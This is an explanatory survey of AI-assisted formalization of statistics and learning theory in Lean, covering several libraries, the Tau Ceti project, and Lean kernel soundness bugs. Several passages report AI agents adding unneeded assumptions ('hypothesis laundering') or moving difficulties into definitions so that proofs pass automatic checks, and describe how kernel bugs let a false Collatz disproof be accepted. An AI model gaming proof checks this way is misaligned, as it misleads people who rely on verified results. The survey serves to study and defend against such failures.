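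FormalSLT, one of the libraries that overlap with the work on Rademacher complexity, accepts an AI-written change only if the library builds and the change passes automatic checks of its proofs and axioms, according to *From Agents to Axioms*, a 2026 workshop paper. Many of FormalSLT's newer theorems hold at all sample sizes at once. An ordinary 95% bound applies to one sample size chosen in advance, so someone who recomputes it after every new example has more than a 5% chance of seeing it fail at some point. Reservoir lists a PAC-Bayes version that avoids this problem. In PAC-Bayes bounds, a learner chooses a probability distribution over models, with a penalty for moving away from a distribution fixed beforehand.

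| Library | Lines of Lean | Theorems and lemmas | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 30,000 | over 1,000 | Concentration and regression |
| Wei and colleagues | 80,700 | about 1,000 | Estimators in large samples |
| FormalSLT, workshop version | 20,080 | 412 | Generalization bounds |
| *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* | 21,522 | 354 | Which classes are learnable |

Two smaller projects used AI to examine textbook arguments. In *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, Coretto (2026) directed three AI systems to formalize five classical results in 2,840 lines of code. He identified 32 mathematical conditions that the proofs depend on. His sources state 22 of these and take nine for granted. The remaining one concerns a standard proof that maximum likelihood estimates are approximately normal. The proof evaluates an average at a point that depends on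 the sample, but it cites the law of large numbers, which covers only fixed points. To see the difference, let fₙ(θ) be 1 if θ = 1/n and 0 otherwise. At every fixed θ, fₙ(θ) tends to 0, but at the moving point θ = 1/n it is always 1. The proof's conclusion is correct, and textbooks contain results that fill the gap.

*From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) describes an ongoing formalization of Shum's own probability textbook, with 81 definitions and 127 theorems in 14 chapters. An AI agent drafts the Lean code, and Shum compares its statements with the book by hand. The agent found a theorem that was false as written because it omitted a condition the book had introduced elsewhere. The theorem concerned a generalization of the Riemann integral and stated that a function is integrable on an interval whenever it is integrable on two halves of the interval.

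### Gaussian concentration

The generalization bounds in the Rademacher project rely on McDiarmid's inequality, which requires a limit on how much one variable can change the result. Normally distributed noise can be arbitrarily large, so Zhang and colleagues needed another inequality.

Let X be a list of n independent standard normal variables, and let f be a function of such lists. The function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance s changes its value by at most L·s. For every t > 0, the theorem states that

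P( |f(X) − E[f(X)]| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2L²)).

The number of variables doesn't appear in the bound. For example, the length of the vector X is a 1-Lipschitz function, and with n = 10,000 its expected value is very close to 100. For t = 3, the bound is 2·exp(−4.5), or about 0.022, so the length is between about 97 and 103 with probability at least 97.8%. With a million variables, the expected length is about 1,000, and the length is still within 3 of it with the same minimum probability.

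The proof measures how much a positive random variable Y fluctuates by

Ent(Y) = E[Y·ln Y] − E[Y]·ln E[Y],

which is zero when Y is constant. The main ingredient is the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which bounds this quantity for the square of a smooth function g:

Ent(g(X)²) ≤ 2·E[‖∇g(X)‖²].

Suppose that f is smooth, so that its gradient ∇f has length at most L. Take λ > 0 and let g be exp(λf/2), whose gradient is (λ/2)·g·∇f. The inequality becomes

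Ent(exp(λf(X))) ≤ (λ²L²/2)·E[exp(λf(X))].

Write M(λ) for the expectation on the right. The left-hand side equals λM′(λ) − M(λ)·ln M(λ). Dividing both sides by λ²M(λ) shows that the derivative of ln M(λ)/λ is at most L²/2. As λ approaches 0, ln M(λ)/λ approaches E[f(X)], so integrating gives

ln M(λ) ≤ λ·E[f(X)] + λ²L²/2.

In Mathlib's terms, f(X) − E[f(X)] is sub-Gaussian with parameter L². The rest of the proof is the same as for Hoeffding's inequality, with λ = t/L².

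Mathlib lacked the logarithmic Sobolev inequality and most of what leads up to it. Zhang and colleagues first proved an inequality for random signs. Let S be the sum of n random signs divided by √n. Flipping one sign moves S by 2/√n and changes g(S) by about 2g′(S)/√n. The squares of these n changes add up to about 4g′(S)². The inequality for signs bounds Ent(g(S)²) by half the expectation of this sum. As n grows, the distribution of S approaches a normal distribution by the central limit theorem, and the bound becomes the logarithmic Sobolev inequality for a single normal variable. According to Coretto, Mathlib also lacked the central limit theorem in February 2026.

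To go from one variable to n, the team proved that Ent(Y) is at most the expected sum of the values of Ent obtained by letting one variable vary at a time. The proof uses a formula for Ent as a supremum, which they also had to formalize.

The last gap is that a Lipschitz function can have corners, as the length of a vector does at the origin. The team replaced f(x) with a weighted average of its values close to x. This average is smooth, is still L-Lipschitz, and differs from f by at most a constant times the averaging distance. The team then let this distance shrink to zero. Textbooks often skip such approximation arguments.

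### Error rates for regression

In the regression model, each label is yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + σwᵢ, where f* is unknown and wᵢ is standard normal noise. Least squares chooses the function f̂ in a class that has the smallest sum of squared errors. How far the noise can mislead it depends on the largest value over the class of

(1/n)·Σ wᵢ·(f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)).

Sonoda and colleagues control deviations over a whole class of functions. Zhang and colleagues get faster rates by considering only functions whose root-mean-square distance from f* over the sample is at most δ. The quantity inside the supremum then has absolute value at most δ/√n times the length of the noise vector, and the supremum is a Lipschitz function of the noise with constant L = δ/√n. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, L is 0.001, so the supremum is within 0.003 of its expectation with probability at least 97.8%.

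To bound the expectation itself, the team proved Dudley's entropy integral for any family of random variables whose differences are sub-Gaussian, under some conditions such as continuity. The version by Sonoda and colleagues covers only averages with random signs.

For linear regression, the average squared distance between f̂ and f* is at most a constant times σ²r/n with high probability, where r is the number of linearly independent features. If the absolute values of d weights sum to at most R, the rate is of order R·√(ln d/n), so there can be far more features than examples. These results compare f̂ with f* only at the sample inputs. For new inputs, Zhang and colleagues refer to a textbook corollary.

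### Checked theorems that claim too little

Coretto's last case study is the LASSO, a regression method that penalizes large weights. Its error bound holds unless one of two bad events occurs. In his first version of one theorem, the probability of one bad event was at most c₁/p for some constant c₁ that could depend on the number of examples n and the number of features p. Choosing c₁ = p makes this bound 1, which holds for any probability, so the theorem was true but almost empty. A complete proof would still have compiled. Coretto noticed the problem by reading the statement. The final version takes the constants as given and uses the same ones in its assumptions and its conclusion.

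The linear regression theorem in Zhang and colleagues' paper has the same fault. It fixes the sample size, the inputs, the true function and the estimator before stating that positive constants C₁ and C₂ exist for which the error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r). With everything else fixed, a large enough C₁ makes this true even for an estimator that ignores the data and always predicts 1,000. The intended theorem has one pair of constants for all sample sizes and models. The team's general error bound has explicit constants, so the repair is probably small. The team caught three other bad statements by constructing counterexamples, which can't work here because the statement is true.

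A theorem can also be too weak because it assumes too much. The local asymptotic minimax theorem, one of the five in the asymptotic statistics project, limits how accurate any estimator can be. Suppose the data are n independent normal measurements with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the estimator's error is multiplied by √n. In the limit, the worst expected loss over values near θ is at least the expected loss of a standard normal error. The loss must be symmetric, and the errors whose loss is below any given level must form a convex set. For example, the loss could be 1 if the rescaled error is beyond ±1.96 and 0 otherwise. The theorem then implies that, for large n, no estimator can keep its error within 1.96/√n much more than 95% of the time at all nearby values of θ.

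When agents got stuck on the proof, they added four assumptions to the theorem, a practice Wei and colleagues call "hypothesis laundering". One required the loss to grow without limit as the error grows, and another required it to be continuous. Either would exclude the loss in the example. The code still compiled, with no missing proofs and only the standard axioms, so automatic checks like those of FormalSLT would probably have accepted it.

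In the theorem for infinitely many parameters, agents moved two such assumptions into the definitions of the objects involved. This shortened the theorem's list of assumptions, but users would still have had to prove the same conditions to construct the objects.

Definitions can also miss the intended notion by accident. Shum's first Lean version of the variance did not require the mean to be finite. Suppose a variable equals 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its mean is infinite, but Lean's integral would give a mean of 0, and then a variance of 0, as if it were constant. Shum fixed this by requiring proofs of integrability.

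Some extra assumptions are merely a nuisance. The general error bound of Zhang and colleagues assumes that certain suprema are bounded and integrable, and that some function in the class lies at a particular distance from f*. None of these assumptions is needed, although Zhang and colleagues describe the integrability and distance conditions as essential ones that textbooks usually miss. The suprema are Lipschitz functions of normal noise, so they are always finite and integrable. If no function lies at the required distance, the theorem's other assumptions force every function to be closer, and the bound holds trivially. Users currently have to prove these conditions for every new class.

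### Auditing the assumptions

Wei and colleagues gave one agent the sole task of comparing Lean statements with the textbook. The agent keeps a record, with a page reference and a quotation, for every assumption of a main theorem and every condition inside a definition the theorem uses. An assumption is acceptable if the book states it, if the book's wording implies it, or if it is needed to express the book's claim in Lean. For example, the book describes a limit distribution that "has covariance matrix" Σ, which implies that the expected squares are finite.

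By default, the system removes any other assumption and looks for a different proof. If a counterexample or a persistent obstacle suggests that the theorem needs the assumption, the user decides whether to keep it. Under this rule, the agents dropped all four added assumptions from the minimax theorem and followed the book's argument more closely. For the theorem for infinitely many parameters, they had to replace the whole proof strategy.

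A program also stores the exact statements of the main theorems and the definitions they use. It rejects a change to any of them unless the same change updates the auditor's records. An AI agent and the people who read its records still have to judge whether a statement matches the book. Wei and colleagues do not measure how often the auditor is wrong.

A theorem can also pass the audit and be less general than the one in the book. The final minimax theorem assumes that the rescaled errors do not escape to infinity and that the loss is lower semicontinuous, a weak form of continuity. Van der Vaart adds these restrictions at the start of the proof rather than in the theorem's statement, and they pass the audit. The theorem for infinitely many parameters covers only the case that van der Vaart proves first.

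The auditor also judges whether a theorem's assumptions can all hold at once. A worked example in Lean would prove that they can. Coretto provides one for his theorem on exchanging derivatives and integrals, proving that its assumptions hold for normal distributions with an unknown mean. Such an example would not have exposed the problem with the regression theorem, which is in its conclusion.

### What other projects can reuse

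Several of these libraries prove the same results with different definitions. Zhang and colleagues, Sonoda and colleagues and FormalSLT each prove a form of Dudley's bound. Zhang and colleagues define the covering number of a set by counting balls whose centres may lie outside it, while Sonoda and colleagues require centres inside the set. For the set containing only 0 and 1 and balls of radius 1/2, the first definition gives one ball, centred at 1/2, and the second gives two. A bound in terms of the smaller number implies the same bound in terms of the larger one, but deriving the first from the second requires changing the radius.

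Definitions also differ from Mathlib's. Mathlib's definition of a sub-Gaussian variable requires exp(tX) to be integrable. Zhang and colleagues omit this condition from their definition of a sub-Gaussian process and add it to Dudley's theorem as a separate assumption. The theorem is correct, but the definition alone admits processes with extremely heavy tails, because Lean sets the infinite expectations to 0. Proving anything useful about tails therefore requires the extra assumption.

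Convergence in distribution has three formal definitions. Wei and colleagues wrote their own, Coretto adapted an older one from Mathlib, and Mathlib has since changed that definition so that the limit no longer has to be defined on the same probability space as the sequence. Shum avoids most of this trouble by proving that the textbook's definitions agree with Mathlib's and then applying Mathlib's theorems. For example, the textbook defines the integral of a non-negative function using functions that take finitely many values. Once Shum had proved that this integral equals Mathlib's, the textbook's monotone convergence theorem followed from Mathlib's version.

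The libraries also use different versions of Lean. In October, Coretto compared the statistical libraries of 2026 and found that they used six versions in total and that only one library built on another. Coretto's own code uses Mathlib from February. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* uses a test version of Lean 4.29.0, which is older than the version FormalSLT uses.

Reservoir lists a new library, StatsMLlib, which combines the code of Zhang and colleagues with that of Sonoda and colleagues. It has a release, 4.35.0, and rules for where each subject belongs in the library. A learning project could import Dudley's theorem and the Rademacher bounds together, without first moving one of them to another Lean version.

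None of these papers reports that Mathlib has accepted any of the new code. Other contributors have meanwhile added a central limit theorem to Mathlib. Wei and colleagues consider a substantial part of their library suitable for Mathlib, but that part is spread over many of the library's 151 files. Somebody would have to extract it, restate it with Mathlib's definitions and take it through review.

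## Tau Ceti: a shared library written by AI

The AI-written libraries of statistics use different definitions and different versions of Lean, and Mathlib's reviewers have little time to help merge them. Tau Ceti is an attempt to have AI agents build one shared library instead. People decide what the library should contain and set the standards for its code, and the agents write, review and repair all the code. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating the project with academic and industry groups, and Tau Ceti's own description calls it an experiment.

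### From a roadmap to accepted code

Work on a subject starts with a roadmap, a plan for formalizing it, written mostly in ordinary prose. People write the roadmaps, with AI's help if they like, and other people review every change to them.

An agent works on one task at a time. It deals with existing pull requests that need repairs or a review before starting anything new from a roadmap. Contributors register substantial work in advance so that other agents don't take it on. A pull request can add at most 3,000 lines, and a new file can have at most 1,250 lines.

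After automatic checks of style and documentation, AI reviewers judge the code against a set of rubrics, each covering one aspect, such as correctness, generality, naming or the reuse of existing results. People write and update the rubrics. A reviewer can approve the code, ask for changes or block it, and the author can revise the code or reply and get another review. People can report problems in the library but leave the repairs to agents.

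The rubrics are adversarial. Reviewers have to look for vacuous theorems, definitions that miss their intended meaning, and "pushing around the lump in the carpet", which means moving a difficulty elsewhere instead of solving it. The AI-written statistics libraries had all of these faults. For example, agents moved a difficulty elsewhere when they put two assumptions of a theorem into the definitions it used.

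Before code enters the library, an audit also traces every axiom its theorems use, including those inherited from other theorems. This would reveal an axiom that somebody had added in another file. It can't reveal an unnecessary assumption in a theorem's own statement, so reviewers have to catch those.

The reviewers are AI models too, perhaps the same ones that wrote the code, and they may overlook the same mistakes. The developers have prototypes that use human and AI judges to compare reviews, and Tau Ceti keeps an archive of past reviews for this purpose. The project's description gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how many bad statements get through. The developers have built a feature that starts reviews automatically, but it is switched off, and contributors run the reviews themselves for now.

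The developers accept that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, but expect trust to grow as agents prove more theorems about each definition and connect it to other parts of mathematics. For example, Shum's first definition of the variance could give 0 for a variable with an infinite mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, a variable with variance 0 equals its mean with probability 1. An agent trying to prove the inequality for this definition would have failed, which would have revealed the problem.

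### Keeping up with Mathlib

Tau Ceti builds on Mathlib and always follows its design decisions. If Mathlib defines independence through Markov kernels, Tau Ceti has to do the same. The developers won't submit anything from Tau Ceti to Mathlib, although Mathlib's contributors may take what they want and improve it. This spares Mathlib's reviewers a large number of pull requests, but a theorem moves into Mathlib only if a person there decides to do the work.

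Every hour a program looks for the newest version of Mathlib that builds. It opens a single pull request to move Tau Ceti to that version, and the target stays fixed while agents repair whatever the move breaks. An update can take more than an hour, and agents can save partial repairs and continue later. The update must pass the full set of checks, the axiom audit and review before it enters the library. The program then picks the next target.

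The "merely-true" proposal would delete broken files, whereas repairing them is similar to what Isabelle's developers do for the Archive of Formal Proofs. If the repairs work, users will be able to combine any two Tau Ceti theorems without first moving one to another Lean version.

### No roadmap for probability yet

In early December 2026, Tau Ceti's description listed roadmaps for universal covers, the Jacobian challenge, reductive algebraic groups, partial differential equations, two kinds of Floer homology, and multiquadratic fields with genus theory. Most of these topics are in algebra, geometry and topology. None is in probability or statistics, and neither were any of the themes the project listed in August.

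Someone who wants learning theory in the library could propose a roadmap for it. Most of the results it needs are "foundational", which the project's rules define as roughly anything that graduate students at a specialist conference would know. Tau Ceti doesn't wait for other projects to finish foundational results, though it makes exceptions for students. In recent research, it will leave out results that someone else has credibly registered an intention to formalize.

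AI agents are already formalizing probability elsewhere. On the Prove2Me platform, agents formalize papers and textbooks theorem by theorem. Its home page, *Scaling Math Formalization*, lists a project on the central limit theorem for Markov chains. Statisticians use this theorem to put error bars on simulations in which each step depends on the last. In Degenne's weather example, two thirds of days are good in the long run, and the share of good days observed over n days has a standard error of about 0.72/√n. Treating the days as independent would understate the error as 0.47/√n. The project covers six sets of conditions under which the theorem holds, and its general results on Markov chains could have other uses.

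Three other projects collect formal mathematics in different ways. Lean Pool is an archive of independent projects, written by people or AI, that don't have to fit together. Palomar is a registry of projects aimed at specific results. It accepts projects that depend on Tau Ceti only if they use one of the library's tagged versions, which come with a security audit. In the Mathlib Initiative's Formal Frontier, AI agents turn mathematical texts into formal libraries. Alonso counted 41 such libraries in October 2026.

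### Thirteen million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem

Tau Ceti's requirement that code be reusable reflects a dispute about how quickly AI should formalize mathematics. Both sides cite the complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that an internal Claude model wrote in 11 days in August 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995.

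Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines, with only occasional instructions from one researcher. By comparison, Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing balls in three dimensions, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of which theorem statements depend on which. An agent can use the graph to choose its next theorem without remembering the whole project. The Brownian motion team's blueprint served the same purpose for human volunteers.

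The result looks quite different from a library. Ullrich (2026), in a post on the code's performance, counted 60,475 files, against 8,312 in Mathlib. The median file has 63 lines, against 186 in Mathlib. Anthropic's written guide to the proof also reports 533,000 lemmas local to individual proof files, and says that Mathlib would not accept the code in its present form.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed that it checks. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, reports that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Buzzard is excited about what the achievement implies for checking new research, but thinks it tells mathematicians essentially nothing about the theorem itself, which hardly anyone doubted. His own project continues because he also promised to add number theory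 to Mathlib and to write a document that lets readers explore the proof.

### How fast to formalize

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, October 2026), Buzzard and six other prominent Lean users make the case for caution. They call a poor formalization worse than none and argue that formal code is worth little if nobody uses it. When a theorem is not in doubt, they say, formalizing it is valuable for what people can do with the result, such as generalizing it or applying it elsewhere. They think the code for Fermat's Last Theorem probably has little lasting value.

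Their other example is Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formalization that another team had started. The original team tried to clean up the AI-written code, found that it wasn't worth the effort, and discarded the code. They then wrote their own version, still with a lot of help from AI.

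Avigad and colleagues also worry that a failed attempt to formalize everything would discourage good research and make it hard to try again, though they do not oppose trying. According to Alonso's summary, they expect that AI could formalize most of mathematics within three years, and they want more resources for Tau Ceti and Formal Frontier. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a meeting of 32 mathematicians, similarly recommends that subject experts guide the construction of reusable formal libraries.

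Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, argues for formalizing mathematics quickly. His example is the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The disproof is short but depends on class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib did not have. A formal version that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, and one that proved everything took 1.2 million. Nearly all the work went into older mathematics, and the next project that needs class field theory may have to repeat it. Asher wants this work done once, for everyone, through the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Jared Duker Lichtman launched in September 2026. Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about ten billion lines.

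This argument supports building a shared library more than it supports building it quickly. Asher himself says that the code for Fermat's Last Theorem would be hard to build on, because it proves many general results only in the special cases it needs. He wants a single library in which each concept has one definition, as do Avigad and colleagues. The conflicting definitions in the statistical libraries support their view that definitions should come first.

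Size is also a problem. Asher says that building the code for Fermat's Last Theorem takes about five and a half hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. At that rate, ten billion lines would take the same machine almost six months, and a change to a basic definition in Mathlib could require rebuilding most of them. Asher acknowledges that Lean would need to spread this work over many machines.

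The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving takes a position between the two sides and would hold definitions and statements to strict standards and proofs to looser ones. This suits Lean, where a proof that cites a theorem depends only on the theorem's statement. Replacing a clumsy proof therefore doesn't break other proofs, but changing a definition can break every proof that uses it. The worst faults in the AI-written statistics were also in statements and definitions. However, clumsy proofs still take time to compile and may need repairs when Mathlib changes. Tau Ceti is stricter than Irving's proposal, since its rubrics also cover the quality of proofs.

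None of this matters much to someone who only wants to check a new result. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, is written for mathematicians in this position and treats building a reusable library as a separate task. A learning theorist who is unsure about a new bound could benefit from a formal proof even if nobody reads or reuses it. Avigad and colleagues accept that it was valuable to check the correctness of OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, whose written proof is mostly incomprehensible.

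### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

If nobody reads a proof, users have to rely on the checking kernel to reject mistakes. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it because of one of the bugs that its developers fixed that month. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.

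The bug, issue 14576, was in how the checking kernel handles certain data types. Lean users define many types by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. Here the new type, trees, appears inside an existing type, lists, so the checking kernel generates a helper type for lists of trees. Some types also have a "phantom" parameter, which none of their members use. The checking kernel left phantom parameters out of the helper type and so never checked what a user had supplied for them. A user could therefore supply an invalid expression and prove "False", from which any statement follows.

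The developers explain, in a passage skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that Lean normally catches the invalid expression before it reaches the checking kernel, so a program has to send the definition to the kernel directly to exploit the bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

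The disproof had also passed the independent checker nanoda, which is written in another programming language. The version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. The proof contained an expression that this version wrongly accepted, in the place that Lean's checking kernel never inspected. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

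### What independent checkers add

People and AI models found more bugs in the following weeks. One involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. This test sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions, which is harmless on its own. But the kernel also stored earlier results and combined them. After finding that A equals B and B equals C, it would accept that A equals C, even if it rejected this when comparing A and C directly. The results therefore depended on the order of the comparisons, and a carefully built input could use this inconsistency to prove "False". Daniel Selsam, who had developed Certigrad and now works at OpenAI, found the bug with the company's internal models and reported it.

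Another bug let users extract data from proofs. Lean forbids this because it treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. One proof that "some whole number exists" might use 0 as its example and another might use 1, so if users could recover the example, they could conclude that 0 equals 1. The bug occurred because the checking kernel sometimes failed to detect that it was handling a proof.

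Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains how these bugs affected the independent checkers. One of them, Lean4Lean, is written in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that proving parts of this checker correct exposed an earlier bug in Lean.

| Bug in Lean's checking kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Not affected | Affected |
| Equality depends on earlier questions | Rejects the false proofs | Not reported |
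| Data extracted from proofs | Affected | Probably not affected |
| Memory corruption in very large computations | Not affected | Not reported |

Lean4Lean had the first bug because its developers copied that part of the design from Lean's checking kernel. A second checker helps most when it is written independently, though even then the two can share a mistake, as nanoda and Lean did with the third bug. Each additional checker still makes a false proof harder to construct, but it has to be up to date, as the Collatz case showed.

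These bugs matter more in AI-written code than in honest human work. An agent that tries many ways to get a proof accepted might find one by accident. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects AI models to keep exploiting such bugs. Lean's developers have responded by adding checks to the checking kernel and, according to Lean FRO, plan to invest in more independent ones.

### Reading the statement

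Even a perfect checking kernel can't verify that a theorem means what its readers think. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example that redefines the plus sign for whole numbers to mean multiplication, then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid because 1 times 0 is 0. The file compiles, the list of axioms contains nothing suspicious, and Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

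Lean's display can mislead in other ways. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof displayed with the blue marks Lean uses for checked theorems. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in the checking kernel.

A tool called comparator helps check both the statement and the axioms. It compares the theorem a project has proved with a trusted version of the statement. Anthropic used it to confirm that the agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem exactly as Mathlib states it. That statement takes one line and concerns only whole numbers, so anyone who knows a little Lean can read it.

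A generalization bound is harder to check in this way because its statement relies on definitions of measures, independence and the complexity of a class, which rely on other definitions. Mathlib's reviewers have examined the more basic definitions, so Tau Ceti has a good reason to build on them. For definitions that Mathlib lacks, such as Rademacher complexity, somebody who knows the subject would have to write or read the trusted version. Google DeepMind warns users of *Formal Papers*, its collection of research papers formalized by AI, that humans still need to verify that the Lean statements match the papers. Tau Ceti's developers are working on tools to help people audit long chains of definitions more quickly.

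## Which results are available and which are missing

As of December 2026, someone proving a guarantee about a learning system will usually find part of the theory in a main library and part in a separate repository, and the rest will be missing. The table sorts twelve bodies of theory this way. The main libraries are Mathlib for Lean, HOL-Probability for Isabelle and MathComp-Analysis for Rocq. "Archive" means an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs.

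| Body of theory | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorems | Main library; error bounds separate | Main library | Not found |
| VC theory and uniform laws of large numbers | Separate; Sauer–Shelah lemma in main library | Archive, Sauer–Shelah lemma only | Not found |
| PAC-Bayes bounds | Separate | Not in main library | Not found |
| Concentration for martingales, dependent data and random matrices | Martingales in main library; random matrices separate | Archive, partly | Not found |
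| Ergodic theorems and Markov chain mixing | Separate; one ergodic theorem in main library | Archive | Not found |
| Lower bounds from information theory | Separate; divergence in main library | Divergence in main library | Separate, for communication |
| Asymptotic statistics | Separate | Not in main library | Not found |
| Markov decision processes and convergence of reinforcement learning | Separate | Archive, decision processes only | Separate |
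| Stochastic integrals and differential equations | Separate, integrals in progress | Not in main library | Not found |
| Optimal transport | Not found | Not in main library | Not found |
| Conformal prediction | Not found | Not in main library | Not found |
| Tests valid at any stopping time | Separate | Not in main library | Not found |

Failing to find a result is weak evidence that it hasn't been formalized, because new repositories appear every month and no index covers them all. Isabelle's session graph lists the theories in HOL-Probability, but a result missing from that library may be in one of the more than 900 entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs.

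An ergodic theorem states that averages along one long run of a process approach a fixed value. Mathlib has von Neumann's version, in which the averages converge in mean square, and Gouëzel's 2015 Archive entry has Birkhoff's, in which they converge with probability 1. In Rocq, the FormalML team proved Dvoretzky's theorem and the convergence of two standard methods for solving Markov decision processes.

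Lean has at least part of the theory in ten of the twelve rows, but little of it is in Mathlib. Most of the rest is in repositories that AI models helped write in the past year.

### How Mathlib got its central limit theorem

Isabelle had the central limit theorem in 2014, while Mathlib still lacked it in February 2026. Dekker (2023) asked in Mathlib's public chat what was missing (*Status of the Central limit theorem*). Degenne called the theorem "one of the most embarrassing gaps in our probability library" and wrote a blueprint for it within days.

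By April 2025, volunteers had finished everything except Prokhorov's theorem. A family of distributions is tight if, for every ε > 0, some compact set has probability at least 1 − ε under every distribution in the family. By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence in a tight family has a weakly convergent subsequence. For real-valued variables, Helly's selection theorem would have been enough, as it was in Isabelle. Kalle Kytölä had pointed out in the chat that this approach was much simpler, but the project waited for the general theorem.

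In September 2025, Miyahara Kō saw little recent activity on Prokhorov's theorem and proved nearly all of it. Arav Bhattacharyya, who had taken on the task months earlier, replied that his own proof was almost finished too. Miyahara's version still needed two lemmas, and within eight hours another user had posted proofs of both, generated by an AI system from the company Harmonic.

The delay probably did little harm. In April 2025 Degenne knew of no formalization project that urgently needed the theorem, and learning guarantees mostly need bounds for a fixed sample size. The Berry–Esseen theorem gives such a bound for the normal approximation. For n independent draws from a distribution with variance σ², the approximate probability that their sum is at most x is off by at most Cρ/(σ³√n), where ρ is the expected cube of a draw's absolute distance from the mean and C is a constant below 0.5.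 For 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the error is less than 0.005. ProbabilityApproximation, a Lean library that Asher Yan wrote with ChatGPT 5.6, contains a version of this theorem whose error bound shrinks far from the mean, and another for several dimensions.

A missing theorem can therefore be famous but unimportant for machine learning. A more useful measure is which guarantees can't be formally proved until the theorem is added, and one Lean project has planned its work in roughly this way.

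### Lean Machine Learning

The Lean Machine Learning library grew out of Degenne and Rauber's *Bandit algorithms in Lean*. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several actions, such as showing a particular advertisement, and observes a noisy reward for that action only.

Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm* explains the framework, which is not restricted to bandits. An algorithm consists of a distribution for the first action and, for every later step, a Markov kernel from the history to the next action. An environment consists of Markov kernels from the history and the latest action to the feedback, such as a reward or the gradient of a function.

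Theorems in the library apply to any random sequences of actions and feedback whose conditional distributions match these Markov kernels. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem guarantees that such sequences exist, and another theorem shows that they all have the same joint distribution. A proof can therefore use whichever probability space makes it easiest. Actions and feedback must lie in standard Borel spaces.

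The main example is the UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm. It tries every action once and then always picks the action with the largest value of

average reward so far + √( 2cσ²·ln(n + 2)/N ).

Here n is the index of the latest round, N is the number of times the algorithm has picked the action, σ² is a sub-Gaussian parameter for the rewards, and c is a positive constant. The second term is a bonus for actions that the algorithm has rarely tried.

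Regret is the difference between the expected reward of always playing the best action and the sum of the mean rewards of the actions played. Let Δₐ be the gap between the best action's mean reward and that of action a. After n rounds, the expected regret is at most the sum over all actions of

8cσ²·ln(n + 1)/Δₐ + Δₐ·(2 + 2K),

where K depends only on c and n.

The first term comes from the case where every average is within its bonus of the true mean. If the algorithm picks a in that case, then a's average plus its bonus is at least the best action's mean. But a's average is at most one bonus above a's mean, so Δₐ is at most twice the bonus. Solving for N shows that the algorithm picks a at most about 8cσ²·ln(n + 1)/Δₐ² times, and each pick adds Δₐ to the regret. K accounts for the rounds in which some average is further than its bonus from the true mean. For the best action Δₐ is 0, and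 since Lean defines division by zero to give 0, its whole contribution is 0.

Suppose two advertisements have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and c is 3. After a million rounds the first term is about 830, whereas choosing at random would lose 50,000. After 10,000 rounds it is about 550, more than the 500 that choosing at random would lose, so the bound is informative only for long runs.

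By April 2026, Lean Machine Learning included this theorem, the framework, and a regret bound for Explore-Then-Commit, an algorithm that tries every action a fixed number of times and then keeps choosing the one that performed best.

Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* covers three more years of work and is the closest thing to a list of needs from people who build such a library. In the first year, the developers plan to work on concentration inequalities, decision theory, the information theory behind statistical tests, and online learning. In the second, they plan to add PAC learning, Rademacher complexity, PAC-Bayes bounds, and Markov decision processes. The third year is for neural networks, generalization in deep learning, and advanced reinforcement learning. They also want executable versions of the algorithms, formally connected to the theorems.

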